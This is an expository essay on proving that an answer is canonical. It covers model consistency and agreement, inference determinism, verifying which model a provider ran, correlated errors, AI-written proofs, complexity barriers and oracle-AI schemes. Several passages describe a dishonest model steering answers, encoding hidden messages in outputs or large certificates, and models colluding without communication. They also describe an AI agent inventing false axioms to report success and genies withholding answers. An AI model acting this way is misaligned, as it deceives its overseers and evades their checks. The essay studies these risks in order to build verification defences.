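Someone who cannot check whether an answer is canonical may instead ask an AI model the same question a thousand times, or ask several models, and trust the answer that recurs. Suppose they want a non-square modulo 17 and the canonical answer is 3. The table separates three claims that are easy to confuse.

| Claim | In symbols | Can the answer be 14? |
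|---|---|---|
| A model M repeats its answer | for some y, M(x, r) = y for almost every r | Yes |
| Two models agree | M₁(x) = M₂(x) | Yes |
| No prover can get another answer accepted | for every prover, the verifier outputs s(x) or ⊥ | Only with small probability |

A dishonest model that always replies 14 is perfectly consistent, and it agrees with any other model that does the same. Its answer passes Euler's criterion every time. For this input, the model even meets the definition of a pseudodeterministic algorithm, with 14 as its canonical answer, because the definition allows different algorithms to have different canonical answers.

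Requiring a model to repeat its answer reduces how much a dishonest prover can choose. There are eight non-squares modulo 17, so choosing one gives the prover three bits of freedom. Ten requests give it 30 bits if it can change its answer each time, but only three in total if it must repeat the first. It can still choose which answer to repeat, and each new modulus gives it another choice.

### Eighty replies to one prompt

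A language model writes a reply one token at a time, scoring every possible next token. At temperature zero, the server always takes the highest-scoring token, so the reply should never vary.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* tested this by sending a Qwen3 model of 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

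The replies differed because the number of other requests on the server varied. A server handles requests in batches, and when the batch size changes, the routines on its graphics processors add numbers in a different order and so round differently. When two tokens have almost the same score, this can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the reply then follows from a different word. The researchers wrote routines that keep the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 replies were then identical.

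If the whole text counts as the answer, the original server gave its most common reply only 7.8% of the time, below the two-thirds that pseudodeterminism requires, while the repaired server gave identical replies every time. But the repair did not make the model more honest. The original replies varied because of rounding, and both birthplaces are correct, since Queens is part of New York City.

Models run more slowly when their output must be repeatable. In another test by Thinking Machines Lab, with an 8-billion-parameter model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for repeatable output can slow a whole batch by 56%, and suggests that this may be why people mostly use the feature for debugging and verification. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) reduced the slowdown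 by making every batch the same size during most of the work, which increased throughput by 15% to 324% over the earlier approach. They guarantee the same output for the same prompt and seed only if the weights, sampling settings, hardware and software also stay the same.

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, both offer repeatable modes. The documentation for vLLM's *batch invariance* describes the feature as still under active development. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested both programs by changing batch sizes, splitting prompts differently and reusing stored calculations. With the model Gemma3-4B, every repeatable mode they tested produced some mismatches in the scores. They compared the scores bit by bit, so a mismatch did not necessarily change any words. Their own system, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

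Qin and colleagues also formally define deterministic inference. Under a fixed configuration, two requests with the same prompt and the same initial state of the random sampler must produce identical scores and tokens at every position both replies have reached. They note that this definition does not define correctness. A server that ignored its model and answered 14 to every prompt, with the same scores each time, would satisfy it.

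### Checking which model ran

A provider might save money by running a smaller or compressed model in place of the one it advertises. If inference is deterministic, anyone with the advertised model's weights (the numbers that training produced) can detect this by running that model on the same input and comparing the outputs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for the more common case, in which honest runs differ slightly.

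Above temperature zero, many servers add random noise to each token's score and pick the token with the highest total. In their main method, Token-DiFR, the provider and the verifier use the same seed and therefore the same noise. The verifier then takes these steps:

1. It feeds the prompt and the provider's reply through its own copy of the model.
2. At each position, it takes the highest total and subtracts the total for the token that the provider sent.
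3. It averages these gaps, with a cap on extreme values, and compares the result with the average from trusted runs.

For example, if the verifier's best token has a total of 8.10 and the provider's token has 8.09, rounding could explain the 0.01 gap. A gap of 5 would be much more suspicious.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using nine configurations of each and about a million tokens per configuration. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between provider and verifier, and where they differed, there were usually only two or three candidates. Within 300 tokens, the method could distinguish the original model from a version with weights compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly.

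A second method compares short fingerprints of the model's internal calculations and needs only two tokens to detect the same compression. But the fingerprints alone do not show that the model wrote the text, because a provider could write any text, run it through the correct model and send genuine fingerprints.

Averaging the gaps can also hide occasional deviations by a provider. In one test, the researchers simulated a bug that picked at random between the two top tokens 1% of the time. With the 30-billion-parameter model, the average gap did not reveal this bug when the trusted runs came from several types of hardware. The average did reveal it when the provider and verifier used the same set-up, as did other statistics that give more weight to rare, large gaps. A provider who could choose between two tokens at ten positions in a 1,000-token reply would have ten bits of selection freedom.

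Both methods require the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use them on closed models. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system in which the provider publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule without revealing them. For each reply, the provider then proves that it holds a calculation consistent with the commitment, within set limits.

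By default, those limits let a provider replace just under half of the tokens in every reply. Song chose them to catch common ways of saving money, such as switching to a cheaper model. Lowering the limits to a tenth would require 2,073 random checks per proof instead of 315 and make proofs about 6.6 times as expensive.

Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, also check only part of the calculation. They divided one run of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 into 163 parts and proved five of them, the two that handle the input and output and three chosen at random from the other 161. If exactly one of those 161 parts is wrong, the check has only a 1.9% chance of covering it. They also warn that "a commitment binds particular weights, not a marketing name", so someone still has to confirm that the weights belong to the advertised model.

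### A verified model can still choose 14

Even a perfect check of this kind shows only that the stated model M produces the reply y from the input x and seed r, or y = M(x, r). A canonical answer must instead satisfy y = s(x). A model whose training favours 14 can therefore return 14 and pass, as it can with proofs of execution.

The choice of 14 could also come from a hidden prompt. Song's proof shows that the prompt matches the provider's commitment but does not reveal the prompt's wording. A provider could commit to a prompt that tells the model to reply 14, and every proof would be valid. Song also states that the system does not protect against a model that strategically cuts its reasoning short under the committed prompt.

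These checks still make it harder for a provider to switch models after people have tested one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives the example of a provider that replaces a safety-trained model with a version that refuses fewer requests. Its protocol detects a provider that runs a different model and reports that model's calculations truthfully, but it is not guaranteed to detect every other form of cheating.

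After auditors test a model on an input and seed, they can expect the verified model to give the same reply to that input and seed later. But they don't learn how it responds to other inputs. A model could return the smallest non-square modulo every prime it is given except one 2,048-bit prime, for which it returns a number that encodes a message. Auditors who test random primes would almost certainly miss the exception.

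### When several models agree

Consistent answers can be wrong even when nobody is trying to cheat. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who asked models each question 50 times. On a test of graduate-level science questions with four options, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, gave the same answer in at least 40 of its 50 samples on 77% of the entries, and 48% of those answers were wrong. More consistent answers were more likely to be correct for every model and test in the main study, but the relationship was weak.

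Different models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although no public information links the two. More accurate models tended to agree more in their errors.

Shared errors limit what a majority vote can achieve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was correct on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

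Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. If the models wrongly accept fractions p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose p₁ is 10% and p₂ is 5%. If the errors are independent, both models accept the same 0.5% of the false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, that share rises to about 2.9%, and with a correlation of 0.26, to about 2.2%. Gorbett and colleagues found these correlations for pairs from the same model family and from different families, respectively, when they used one type of probe to read the models' judgements from their internal activity. The shared error rates they measured were 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of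 probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family, so mixing families gave little protection.

Some errors that two models share can be found without knowing the right answers. A tester gives both models two opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and the test finds nothing. A dishonest model can therefore avoid detection by never contradicting itself.

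Agreement can still be a good filter for honest mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of models was unanimous and wrong on only six of 198 science problems. The paper sets two of these aside and traces the other four to assumptions the models shared, such as a convention for reporting enthalpy, a measure of heat content.

When a question has many valid answers, models can agree on a correct answer that was still deliberately chosen. If two models return the same 2,048-bit non-square, they almost certainly did not choose it independently at random. They may both have looked for the smallest, or followed a rule that encodes a message. Models with the same training or aims could arrive at such a rule without communicating. Comparing servers' answers avoids this problem only when at least one server honestly runs a program that the verifier specified.

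### Different proofs of the same code

A study of AI-written proofs shows how much choice can remain after strict checking. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, built a system called CryptoProver and applied it to Curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library used in the messaging app Signal. They kept three things fixed:

- the library's executable code
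- the contracts, which state what each public function requires and guarantees
- a trusted collection of definitions, mathematical facts and axioms

An AI agent had to write all the intermediate statements and proofs that connect the trusted collection to the contracts. Verus, a program that verifies Rust code, then checked the whole library. The agent, using the model Claude Fable 5, finished in 11.4 hours for $466.99, and Verus reported 2,031 successful checks and no errors.

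People had already proved the same library correct, so Sun and colleagues could compare the two proofs. The agent wrote 196 proof functions and the human version had 235, with 88 shared between them. The agent's proof used 48.5% as many lines. The study's breakdown by file matches functions by name and location, so renaming may explain part of the difference in functions.

A second run with the model Claude Opus 4.8 also passed, this time with 2,114 checks. The system also verified another library, RustCrypto's chacha20, which had no earlier proof to compare with. Sun and colleagues conclude that "fixed inputs constrain correctness without prescribing the internal construction".

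The differences don't indicate bad intent. The researchers withheld the human proof from the agent, and an honest person who had never seen it would also have organised the work differently.

An early version of the system produced false successes. It reported that it had proved 97.1% of the library, but an audit found that 11 of its proofs relied on axioms the agent had invented, all but one of which were false for some inputs. An automatic check kept the specifications unchanged throughout, but the rules against inventing axioms and breaking other parts of the library were only in the prompt. The researchers then added automatic checks for both, which make it harder to pass off an unproved claim but still allow many genuine proofs.

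The choice among those proofs could not change what the library does, because its executable code stayed the same, but it can matter to the people who maintain the proof. In a separate run on the same library, the agent called Verus's automatic solver for nonlinear arithmetic 409 times, compared with 92 in the human version. These calls helped make the proof shorter but also harder to follow. If one of these large automatic steps runs out of computing resources, the error message may not show which part of the argument failed.

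## Which questions allow a proof that an answer is the canonical one

A prover can show that its answer is canonical by proving that the answer is valid and that no valid answer comes before it in some fixed order. For example, a prover can show that 3 is the smallest non-square modulo 17 by proving that 3 is not a square and giving square roots of 1 and 2 to rule those numbers out.

The second half is usually harder. One valid answer proves that a valid answer exists, but a proof that none exists must rule out every candidate, and there may be far too many to list.

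Goemans and colleagues generalize this method. Suppose an answer y has k parts, y₁ to yₖ, and the canonical answer is the first valid one in dictionary order. The prover sends y and k proofs. Proof number i shows that no valid answer begins with y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁ and then has a smaller i-th part. Any valid answer earlier than y would have a smaller part at the first place where the two differ, so one of the k proofs rules it out. If the verifier needs time t to check that y is valid and time u to check each proof, it needs about t + k·u in total.

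Such a proof is called doubly efficient if the verifier needs only a vanishing fraction of the time T required to solve the problem, and the prover needs at most a fixed power of T.

### A set that meets every other set

In the hitting set problem, the input is two collections of sets, and a valid answer is a set from the first collection that shares an element with every set in the second. Suppose the second collection is {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {2, 5}. The first collection, in order, is:

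| Candidate | Result |
|---|---|
| {1, 3} | shares nothing with {2, 5} |
| {2, 5} | shares nothing with {3, 4} |
| {2, 4} | meets all three |
| {2, 3} | meets all three |

Both {2, 4} and {2, 3} are valid answers, and {2, 4} is canonical because it comes first. The prover sends {2, 4} along with an element it shares with each set, which are 2, 4 and 2. For each earlier candidate, the prover names a set that the candidate misses, which is {2, 5} for {1, 3} and {3, 4} for {2, 5}. To get {2, 3} accepted, the prover would also have to name a set that {2, 4} misses, but {2, 4} misses none.

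If all the sets together contain m elements, the verifier needs time proportional to m, about as long as it takes to read the input. The prover needs time proportional to m², because it may have to compare every candidate with every set in the second collection.

### Three numbers that sum to zero

In 3-SUM, the input is three lists of n whole numbers, and a valid answer takes one number from each list so that the three add up to zero. The lists (1, 5), (2, 4) and (−9, −7) have two valid answers, since 5 + 2 − 7 and 5 + 4 − 9 both equal zero. The canonical answer is (5, 2, −7), because 2 comes before 4 in the second list.

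The prover must show that no solution starts with 1. Goemans and colleagues use a method by Carmosino and co-authors, in which the prover chooses a prime p and lists every triple whose sum is divisible by p. With p = 3, only one triple that starts with 1 qualifies: 1 + 2 − 9 = −6. The verifier then makes two checks:

1. It counts the triples whose sum is divisible by p, and confirms that the prover's list contains that many different ones.
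2. It adds up each listed triple and confirms that the sum is not exactly zero.

Zero is divisible by every prime, so a real solution would appear on any complete list. If the prover leaves it out, the count is wrong, and if the prover includes it, the verifier finds that the sum is zero.

The verifier can count the triples without going through them. It records how many numbers in each list leave each remainder modulo p, then combines the three records with the fast Fourier transform, a standard method for multiplying polynomials. This takes about p steps. A smaller prime makes the counting faster, but then more triples have a sum divisible by p. When p is around n^1.5, counting takes about as long as checking the triples, of which there are about n³/p = n^1.5. A suitable prime always exists because a non-zero sum of this size is divisible by only about log n primes.

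In the example, the prover must also show that 5 + 2 − 9 is not zero, which the verifier can see at once. A prover that prefers (5, 4, −9) would have to prove that no solution contains both 5 and 2. That proof fails for every prime because 5 + 2 − 7 = 0.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the verifier takes time n^1.5 and the prover n². In 2020 nobody knew how to solve 3-SUM substantially faster than n². *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm by the AI model Claude that takes time n^1.9992. For lists of a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, that is about 989 billion steps instead of a trillion, while the verifier needs a billion. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler algorithm and describes the speed improvements since then as small and incremental.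 So verifying is still much faster than solving.

A verifier that uses randomness can be faster still. *Improved Space Bounds for Subset Sum* (2024) describes a proof by Akmal and co-authors that no triple sums to zero, which such a verifier can check in time close to n. Using that proof in the recipe would bring the time needed to check the canonical answer close to the time needed to read the lists.

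### One optimum out of infinitely many

The goal in linear programming is to find numbers that maximise a weighted sum under linear constraints. An example is maximising x₁ + x₂, where neither number is negative, x₁ + x₂ is at most 4 and x₁ is at most 3. Every point on the line segment from (0, 4) to (3, 1) reaches the maximum of 4, so the prover can choose from infinitely many optimal answers.

Goemans and colleagues take the optimum with the largest x₁ as canonical, using x₂ and any later variables to break ties. Here that is (3, 1). The verifier adds a small bonus to the objective, ε for each unit of x₁ and ε² for each unit of x₂. With ε = 0.1, the new objective is 1.1x₁ + 1.01x₂, which equals 4.31 at (3, 1) and 4.04 at (0, 4).

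The prover then has to show that no permitted point exceeds 4.31. It sends a multiplier for each constraint, 1.01 for x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 and 0.09 for x₁ ≤ 3. The verifier multiplies and adds:

1.1x₁ + 1.01x₂ = 1.01(x₁ + x₂) + 0.09x₁ ≤ 1.01 × 4 + 0.09 × 3 = 4.31.

A point reaches 4.31 only if both constraints hold with equality, so x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. The multipliers solve a second linear program, called the dual. By the strong duality theorem, every linear program with an optimum has a dual solution that proves the optimum this way.

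Duality alone does not single out one answer. In the original problem, the multipliers 1 and 0 prove that the maximum is 4, which certifies both (0, 4) and (3, 1). The bonus makes the optimum unique. It must also be small enough that no corner of the permitted region that falls short of the old maximum can overtake one that reaches it. Goemans and colleagues choose ε from the size of the numbers in the problem and prove that it is always small enough.

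With n variables and constraints, the verifier needs about n² arithmetic steps. The fastest cited solver takes about n^ω, where ω is the exponent for multiplying two n × n matrices (about 2.37 at the time). In *What AI math is like*, Vitalik (2026) reports that AI has since lowered ω to 9/4. This may narrow the gap between solving and verifying in theory, but he adds that most recent AI-discovered algorithms have constant factors too large for them to be useful at any practical size.

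### Counting the earlier solutions

The prover can also rule out earlier answers by proving how many there are. Two strings of zeros and ones are orthogonal if no position contains a 1 in both. The task is to find an orthogonal pair among n strings of length d, and the canonical answer is the first such pair.

The prover sends the coefficients of a polynomial whose value at the i-th of n agreed points is the number of strings orthogonal to the i-th string. Computing all the coefficients would take the verifier too long, but it can compute the true polynomial's value at one random point and compare. Two different polynomials of degree at most 2·n·d agree on at most 2·n·d points, so if the verifier draws its point from a set a million times larger than that, a false polynomial passes with probability at most one in a million. If the polynomial passes, the verifier evaluates it at the n agreed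 points and checks that every string before the first string of the claimed pair has a count of zero. It then finds that string's first partner by direct comparison.

Goemans and colleagues apply these methods to several problems, with the following times apart from logarithmic factors:

| Problem | Verifier | Prover |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting set, m elements in total | m | m² |
| 3-SUM, lists of n numbers | n^1.5 | n² |
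| Linear program, n variables and constraints | n² | n^ω |
| Orthogonal pair, n strings of length d | nd | n²d² |
| Triangle in a graph whose three weights sum to zero, n points | n^(2+ω/3) | n³ |
| Clique of 10 points in a graph, n points | n⁷ | n¹⁰ |

The prover does little more work than it would to find any valid answer by the straightforward method. But a computer can solve all these problems in polynomial time without a prover. Finding a clique becomes much harder if its size can grow with the graph, and this causes problems for the recipe.

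### Why satisfiability resists the recipe

The verifier can quickly check that an assignment satisfies a formula. To prove that it is the first satisfying assignment, the prover must show, for each variable set to true, that no satisfying assignment agrees with it on the earlier variables and sets this one to false. Each of these steps requires proving that some formula has no satisfying assignment.

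Nobody knows how to give every unsatisfiable formula a short proof of unsatisfiability. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a fast program can check, and coNP is the class in which every "no" has one. Satisfiability is in NP but is not known to be in coNP. It is also NP-complete, which means that a fast program can translate every other problem in NP into it.

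A cleverer choice of canonical answer might avoid the problem, since nothing requires it to be the first in dictionary order. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is unlikely to work. If any NP-complete problem had a pseudodeterministic proof with a constant number of rounds, two things would follow:

- NP would lie in coNP/poly. Every "no" for a problem in NP would then have a short proof, given an advice string that depends only on the length of the input.
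- The polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level. The hierarchy is a sequence of classes that starts with NP, where each level allows one more alternation between "there is" and "for all". After a collapse, the levels above the third would add nothing.

Complexity theorists generally expect both to be false.

### How a canonical answer would prove unsatisfiability

The argument turns a pseudodeterministic proof for satisfiability into short proofs that formulas are unsatisfiable. The first step is to remove the verifier's coin tosses. A standard conversion reduces the protocol to two messages, in which the verifier sends its coin tosses and the prover replies. Repetition can make the error so small that, for each n-bit input, fewer than one in 2ⁿ⁺¹ coin sequences fail. There are only 2ⁿ inputs, so more than half of all sequences work for every input. One such sequence becomes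 part of the advice, so the prover sends a single message, and whatever it sends, the verifier either outputs the canonical answer or rejects.

The next step is to build a rule that picks a winner from any two formulas A and B, provided that at least one is satisfiable. The rule combines them into a single formula, "A or B", with separate variables for each. The canonical satisfying assignment of this formula makes at least one of them true. The winner is the alphabetically earlier formula if the assignment makes it true, and the other formula otherwise, so an unsatisfiable formula can never win.

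If both formulas are satisfiable, the winner is still fixed. An ordinary validity checker would let the prover choose the winner by sending an assignment that satisfies only the formula it prefers. The rest of the argument depends on removing this choice between the two formulas.

Now compare all satisfiable formulas of a given length in pairs. Suppose there are four of them, with these winners:

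| Pair | A, B | A, C | A, D | B, C | B, D | C, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | B | C | A | B | D | D |

In any such tournament, some formula loses at least half of its comparisons. Here A loses to B and C, so we put A on a list and set B and C aside. Only D remains, so we add it to the list too. Every satisfiable formula of this length is now on the list or beats a formula on it. Each round removes at least half of the remaining formulas, so the list, which completes the advice, needs at most 100 entries for formulas of 100 bits, however many of the 2¹⁰⁰ strings are satisfiable formulas.

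To prove that a formula E is unsatisfiable, the prover shows that E is not on the list and loses to both A and D. For each comparison, it sends the message that makes the verifier output the canonical assignment of the combined formula. An honest prover succeeds because an unsatisfiable formula always loses to a satisfiable one. To convince the verifier that B is unsatisfiable, a dishonest prover would have to show that B loses to A. But B wins under the canonical assignment for that pair, and canonical soundness stops the prover from getting any other assignment accepted.

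The idea of selecting between two formulas comes from Hemaspaandra, Naik, Ogihara and Selman, who in 1996 proved a similar collapse for proofs with one message and no coins. Goldwasser and colleagues extended it to protocols with coins and a constant number of rounds. *Beautiful Structures* (2014), an appreciation of Selman's work, adds that the hierarchy would collapse to its second level even if one-message proofs could only reduce two possible outputs to one. Selman and co-authors later showed that the same collapse would follow from a general way of reducing three possible outputs to two, or any larger number by one. One-message proofs therefore seem unable to guarantee even a small reduction in the prover's choice for all of NP.

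### Questions with proofs for both answers

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe exactly which search problems have constant-round pseudodeterministic proofs. They write the result as

psdAM = search-P^promise-(AM ∩ coAM).

A search problem has such a proof if and only if a deterministic polynomial-time procedure can build a valid answer by asking yes-or-no questions whose correct answers, whether "yes" or "no", a prover can prove in a constant number of rounds. "Promise" means that these proofs need to exist only for a restricted set of questions, provided the procedure stays within that set whenever the input has a valid answer.

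If such a procedure exists, the prover runs it, sends all the questions with their answers, and proves every answer at the same time. The verifier then reruns the procedure with those answers. If the prover lies, its first lie concerns a question that the procedure really asks, so the verifier will almost certainly reject.

Conversely, given a pseudodeterministic proof, a prover can prove the value of any single bit of the canonical answer, whether it is 0 or 1. The prover carries out the whole protocol, and the verifier reads that bit from the output.

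Graph isomorphism fits this description, because a prover can show either that two graphs match or that they don't. So does finding the smallest prime factor of a number, because the complete list of prime factors proves whether the number has a factor below a given limit.

Every search problem in the large class NL allows a proof that an answer is the canonical one. NL contains the problems that a program can solve by guessing, with memory that grows only as the logarithm of the input length. An example is finding a route between two points in a network of one-way links. Programs of this kind can also confirm that no route exists, and Goldwasser and colleagues use this to settle on one route. The program establishes the length of the shortest route, then repeatedly moves to the first neighbour that is one step closer to the destination until it arrives. Different guesses may make the program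 give up, but they can't lead it to a different route.

### What many rounds would demand of the prover

The barrier applies to proofs with a constant number of rounds. If the number of rounds can grow with the input, a prover can show that an assignment is the first one that satisfies a formula. This follows from the theorem IP = PSPACE, which states that interactive proofs can establish any claim that a program can decide with a polynomial amount of memory. A program can decide this claim by checking the earlier assignments one at a time and reusing the same memory for each, although this may take exponential time.

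The sum-check protocol shows what the prover has to do. Take the formula "x or y", which has three satisfying assignments. The polynomial P(x, y) = x + y − xy equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so adding up its values over all four assignments gives 3. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the total is 0:

1. The verifier asks for the sum over y alone, as a polynomial in x. The true polynomial is x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. To support its claim, the prover has to send something else, such as the constant 0.
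2. The verifier picks a random value, say x = 5. The true polynomial gives 6 there and the prover's gives 0, so the prover now has to defend another false claim, that P(5, 0) + P(5, 1) = 0.
3. The prover again sends the constant 0, this time as a polynomial in y. The verifier picks y = 7 and computes P(5, 7) = 5 + 7 − 35 = −23. This is not 0, so it rejects.

A real verifier works modulo a large prime, so a false polynomial is very unlikely to agree with the true one at the random value.

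A formula with 100 variables needs 100 rounds, and the verifier does little work in each. But in the first round, an honest prover that adds up the values must evaluate the polynomial on about 2¹⁰⁰ assignments. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a prover limited to polynomial memory is powerful enough, and they leave open how powerful the prover must be for such proofs in general.

Recent algorithms reduce the computation this requires, in theory. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes an algorithm from OpenAI that counts the satisfying assignments of a formula with n variables and a fixed limit on the number of variables per clause. The exponent of its running time grows more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another, found by Claude. Both running times still grow faster than any polynomial, so the algorithms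 do not remove the barrier.

### Limits that need no assumption

The barrier is conditional, because nobody has proved that the hierarchy does not collapse. In communication complexity, where two players each hold part of the input, researchers can prove limits without assuming this. Watson's two theorems of August 2026 are limits of this kind, one for a setting without a prover and one for a setting with a prover. Watson explains the idea behind each in a simpler model, where the measure is how many positions of a string an algorithm reads.

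An example for the theorem without a prover is a 600-bit string in which one half is all zeros and at least 200 of the 300 bits in the other half are ones. The task is to say which half has the ones. If an algorithm reads one random bit from each half, it finds a 1 at least two-thirds of the time, and then it knows the answer for certain.

A pseudodeterministic algorithm must also give a stable answer when the string is all zeros. Suppose it outputs "right" on that string and reads only 30 positions. We then change random zeros in the left half to ones, one at a time. At least 100 zeros remain there throughout, so the algorithm reads the changed position with probability at most 30%. The probability of "right" therefore cannot drop from 2/3 to 1/3 in one step, and the definition allows nothing in between. After 200 changes the algorithm still outputs "right", although all the ones are in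 the left half. To avoid this error, it must read a fixed share of the string, whatever the string's length.

In the theorem with a prover, the input is a table of zeros and ones. The answer is "yes" if some row contains only ones, and "no" if ones make up at most a third of every row. The prover, Merlin, names a row, and the players accept if a random entry in it is 1. If Merlin names a row that is half ones, they accept half the time. Watson proves that, for a two-player version of this problem, every protocol that avoids verdicts this uncertain needs much more communication. The theorem does not concern canonical soundness, because Merlin may still name any row that contains only ones.

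### What the barrier leaves open

Goldwasser and colleagues' barrier is a worst-case result. Under the usual assumptions, it rules out a proof method that works for every satisfiable formula, but a particular formula may still have a short proof that no earlier assignment satisfies it.

The barrier also limits completeness more than soundness. A verifier can require a proof that no earlier answer exists and reject any answer whose proof is missing or too long to check. No prover can then get a non-canonical answer accepted for any formula, but for some formulas even an honest prover will get no answer accepted.

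A verifier could also accept something weaker than a canonical answer. Goldwasser and colleagues contrast their question with a result by Valiant and Vazirani, whose method adds random constraints to a formula so that exactly one satisfying assignment may remain. If a formula has 2¹⁰⁰ satisfying assignments and each constraint removes half of those remaining on average, 100 constraints leave one on average. The remaining assignment depends on the verifier's random choices, so it is not canonical, but the prover can no longer choose freely among 2¹⁰⁰. However, the verifier has to know roughly how many assignments the formula had, and should not draw new constraints each time the prover refuses.

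### Certificates from working solvers

SAT solvers, which are programs that solve satisfiability problems, already produce certificates that a formula has no satisfying assignment. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) uses these certificates in security analysis, where "unsatisfiable" can mean that no attack exists. The same kind of certificate can show that no earlier answer exists.

The formula with clauses (1) "x or y" and (2) "x or not y" is true whenever x is true, so it has two satisfying assignments. If false is ordered before true, the canonical one is x true, y false. The prover has to show that x cannot be false, and can do so in one line, "x must be true, by clauses 1 and 2". To check this, the verifier supposes that x is false. Clause 1 then requires y to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so x cannot be false. To get the assignment with both variables true accepted,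 the prover would have to show that y cannot be false when x is true, but it can be.

Philipp uses the LRAT format, in which each line adds a clause and lists, in order, the earlier clauses that justify it. The checker can be small because it doesn't have to search for anything. The certificates may still be very large. Philipp's checker accepted all 206 in one collection, the largest of which was 4.6 gigabytes. The prover has plenty of room to hide a message in a file that size, so a program should check the file and then delete it.

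Philipp's system also certifies optimal answers. The solver, clingo, gives a solution and then a proof that no other solution has a lower objective value. This shows that the answer is valid but not that it is canonical, because several solutions may share the lowest value. Clingo can compare objectives in order of priority, so a designer could add tie-breaking objectives at lower priorities until only one optimum remains, much like the bonus in linear programming.

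Two independently written checkers both accepted the certificates from 15,662 of the 15,693 clingo runs that attempted one. The other 31 runs produced no valid proof, so a verifier would have to refuse their answers. The test problems come from the same families that the system's developers used while building it, so the success rate may be lower on other problems.

A mistaken "unsatisfiable" would let the prover choose between answers again, because it could hide an earlier answer and offer a later one. Testing the later answer would not reveal this, since that answer is also valid. Philipp found flaws in three proof checkers, and found four solvers, including the widely used z3, that sometimes report "unsatisfiable" wrongly. To guard against such errors, AI agents wrote new checkers, along with formal proofs that any certificate the checkers accept is correct.

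A fifth solver produced valid proofs about a different problem from the one it was given. To confirm that an answer is canonical, a verifier should therefore write the formula for "an earlier answer exists" itself and check that the certificate refutes that exact formula.

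## Oracle AI proposals that rely on there being one acceptable answer

An oracle AI is a system that its owner uses only to answer questions. An owner who expects it to be hostile may want to leave it only one acceptable answer, so that it has nothing to choose. Three proposals try to do this or come close. They differ in what stops the AI from getting another answer accepted: fear of punishment, a proof, or a random draw by the owner.

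### Yes-or-no questions for a genie

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano gives the owner of the bottled genie some leverage. The owner can destroy the genie or free it into another world, from which it cannot affect humans. The owner can also conjure new genies at will. Each genie wants its own freedom more than anything else, even more than it wants to end civilisation.

Suppose the owner wants a proof of a theorem but is afraid to read one that a genie picked. The filter checks the genie's proof, discards it, and reports only whether it was valid. The owner frees the genie if it succeeded and destroys it if it failed. The first genie must find a proof of length 1, the next a proof of length 2, and so on until one succeeds. The owner then asks for a proof of that length that begins with 0 and, if that fails, one that begins with 1. The owner finds each remaining digit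 the same way.

The non-squares modulo 17, written in four binary digits from 3 = 0011 to 14 = 1110, are a small example. The table shows two possible sequences of questions and answers.

| Question | Every genie does its best | The genies steer towards 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0…: yes | 0…: no, although 0011 fits |
| 2 | 00…: yes | 1…: yes |
| 3 | 000…: no, nothing fits | 10…: no, although 1010 fits |
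| 4 | 001…: yes | 11…: yes |
| 5 | 0010: no, it is a square | 110…: yes |
| 6 | 0011: yes | 1100: yes |

In the first run, the owner ends with 0011, which is 3, the smallest non-square. In the second, two genies withhold answers they could have given, and the owner ends with 12. The owner could check each "no" without help when the numbers are this small, but not when the answers are proofs of a hard theorem.

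The filter reports "yes" only when it receives a valid answer, so no genie can fake a "yes", but a "no" means only that no valid answer arrived. The scheme therefore lacks canonical soundness, and the answer is unique only if every genie does its best.

The answer also depends on how able the genies are. Christiano first had the owner ask whether a proof of a given length exists. After a commenter pointed out that this differs from whether the genie can find one, he changed the question to the latter. The owner therefore gets the shortest proof the genies could find, or the earliest of these if there are several, and a cleverer genie might have found a shorter one. In a pseudodeterministic proof, by contrast, the canonical answer depends only on the input and the verifier.

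### Genies that agree to fail

In the comments on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the genies could cooperate without exchanging messages. Each could work out that the others are in the same position and predict what they will do.

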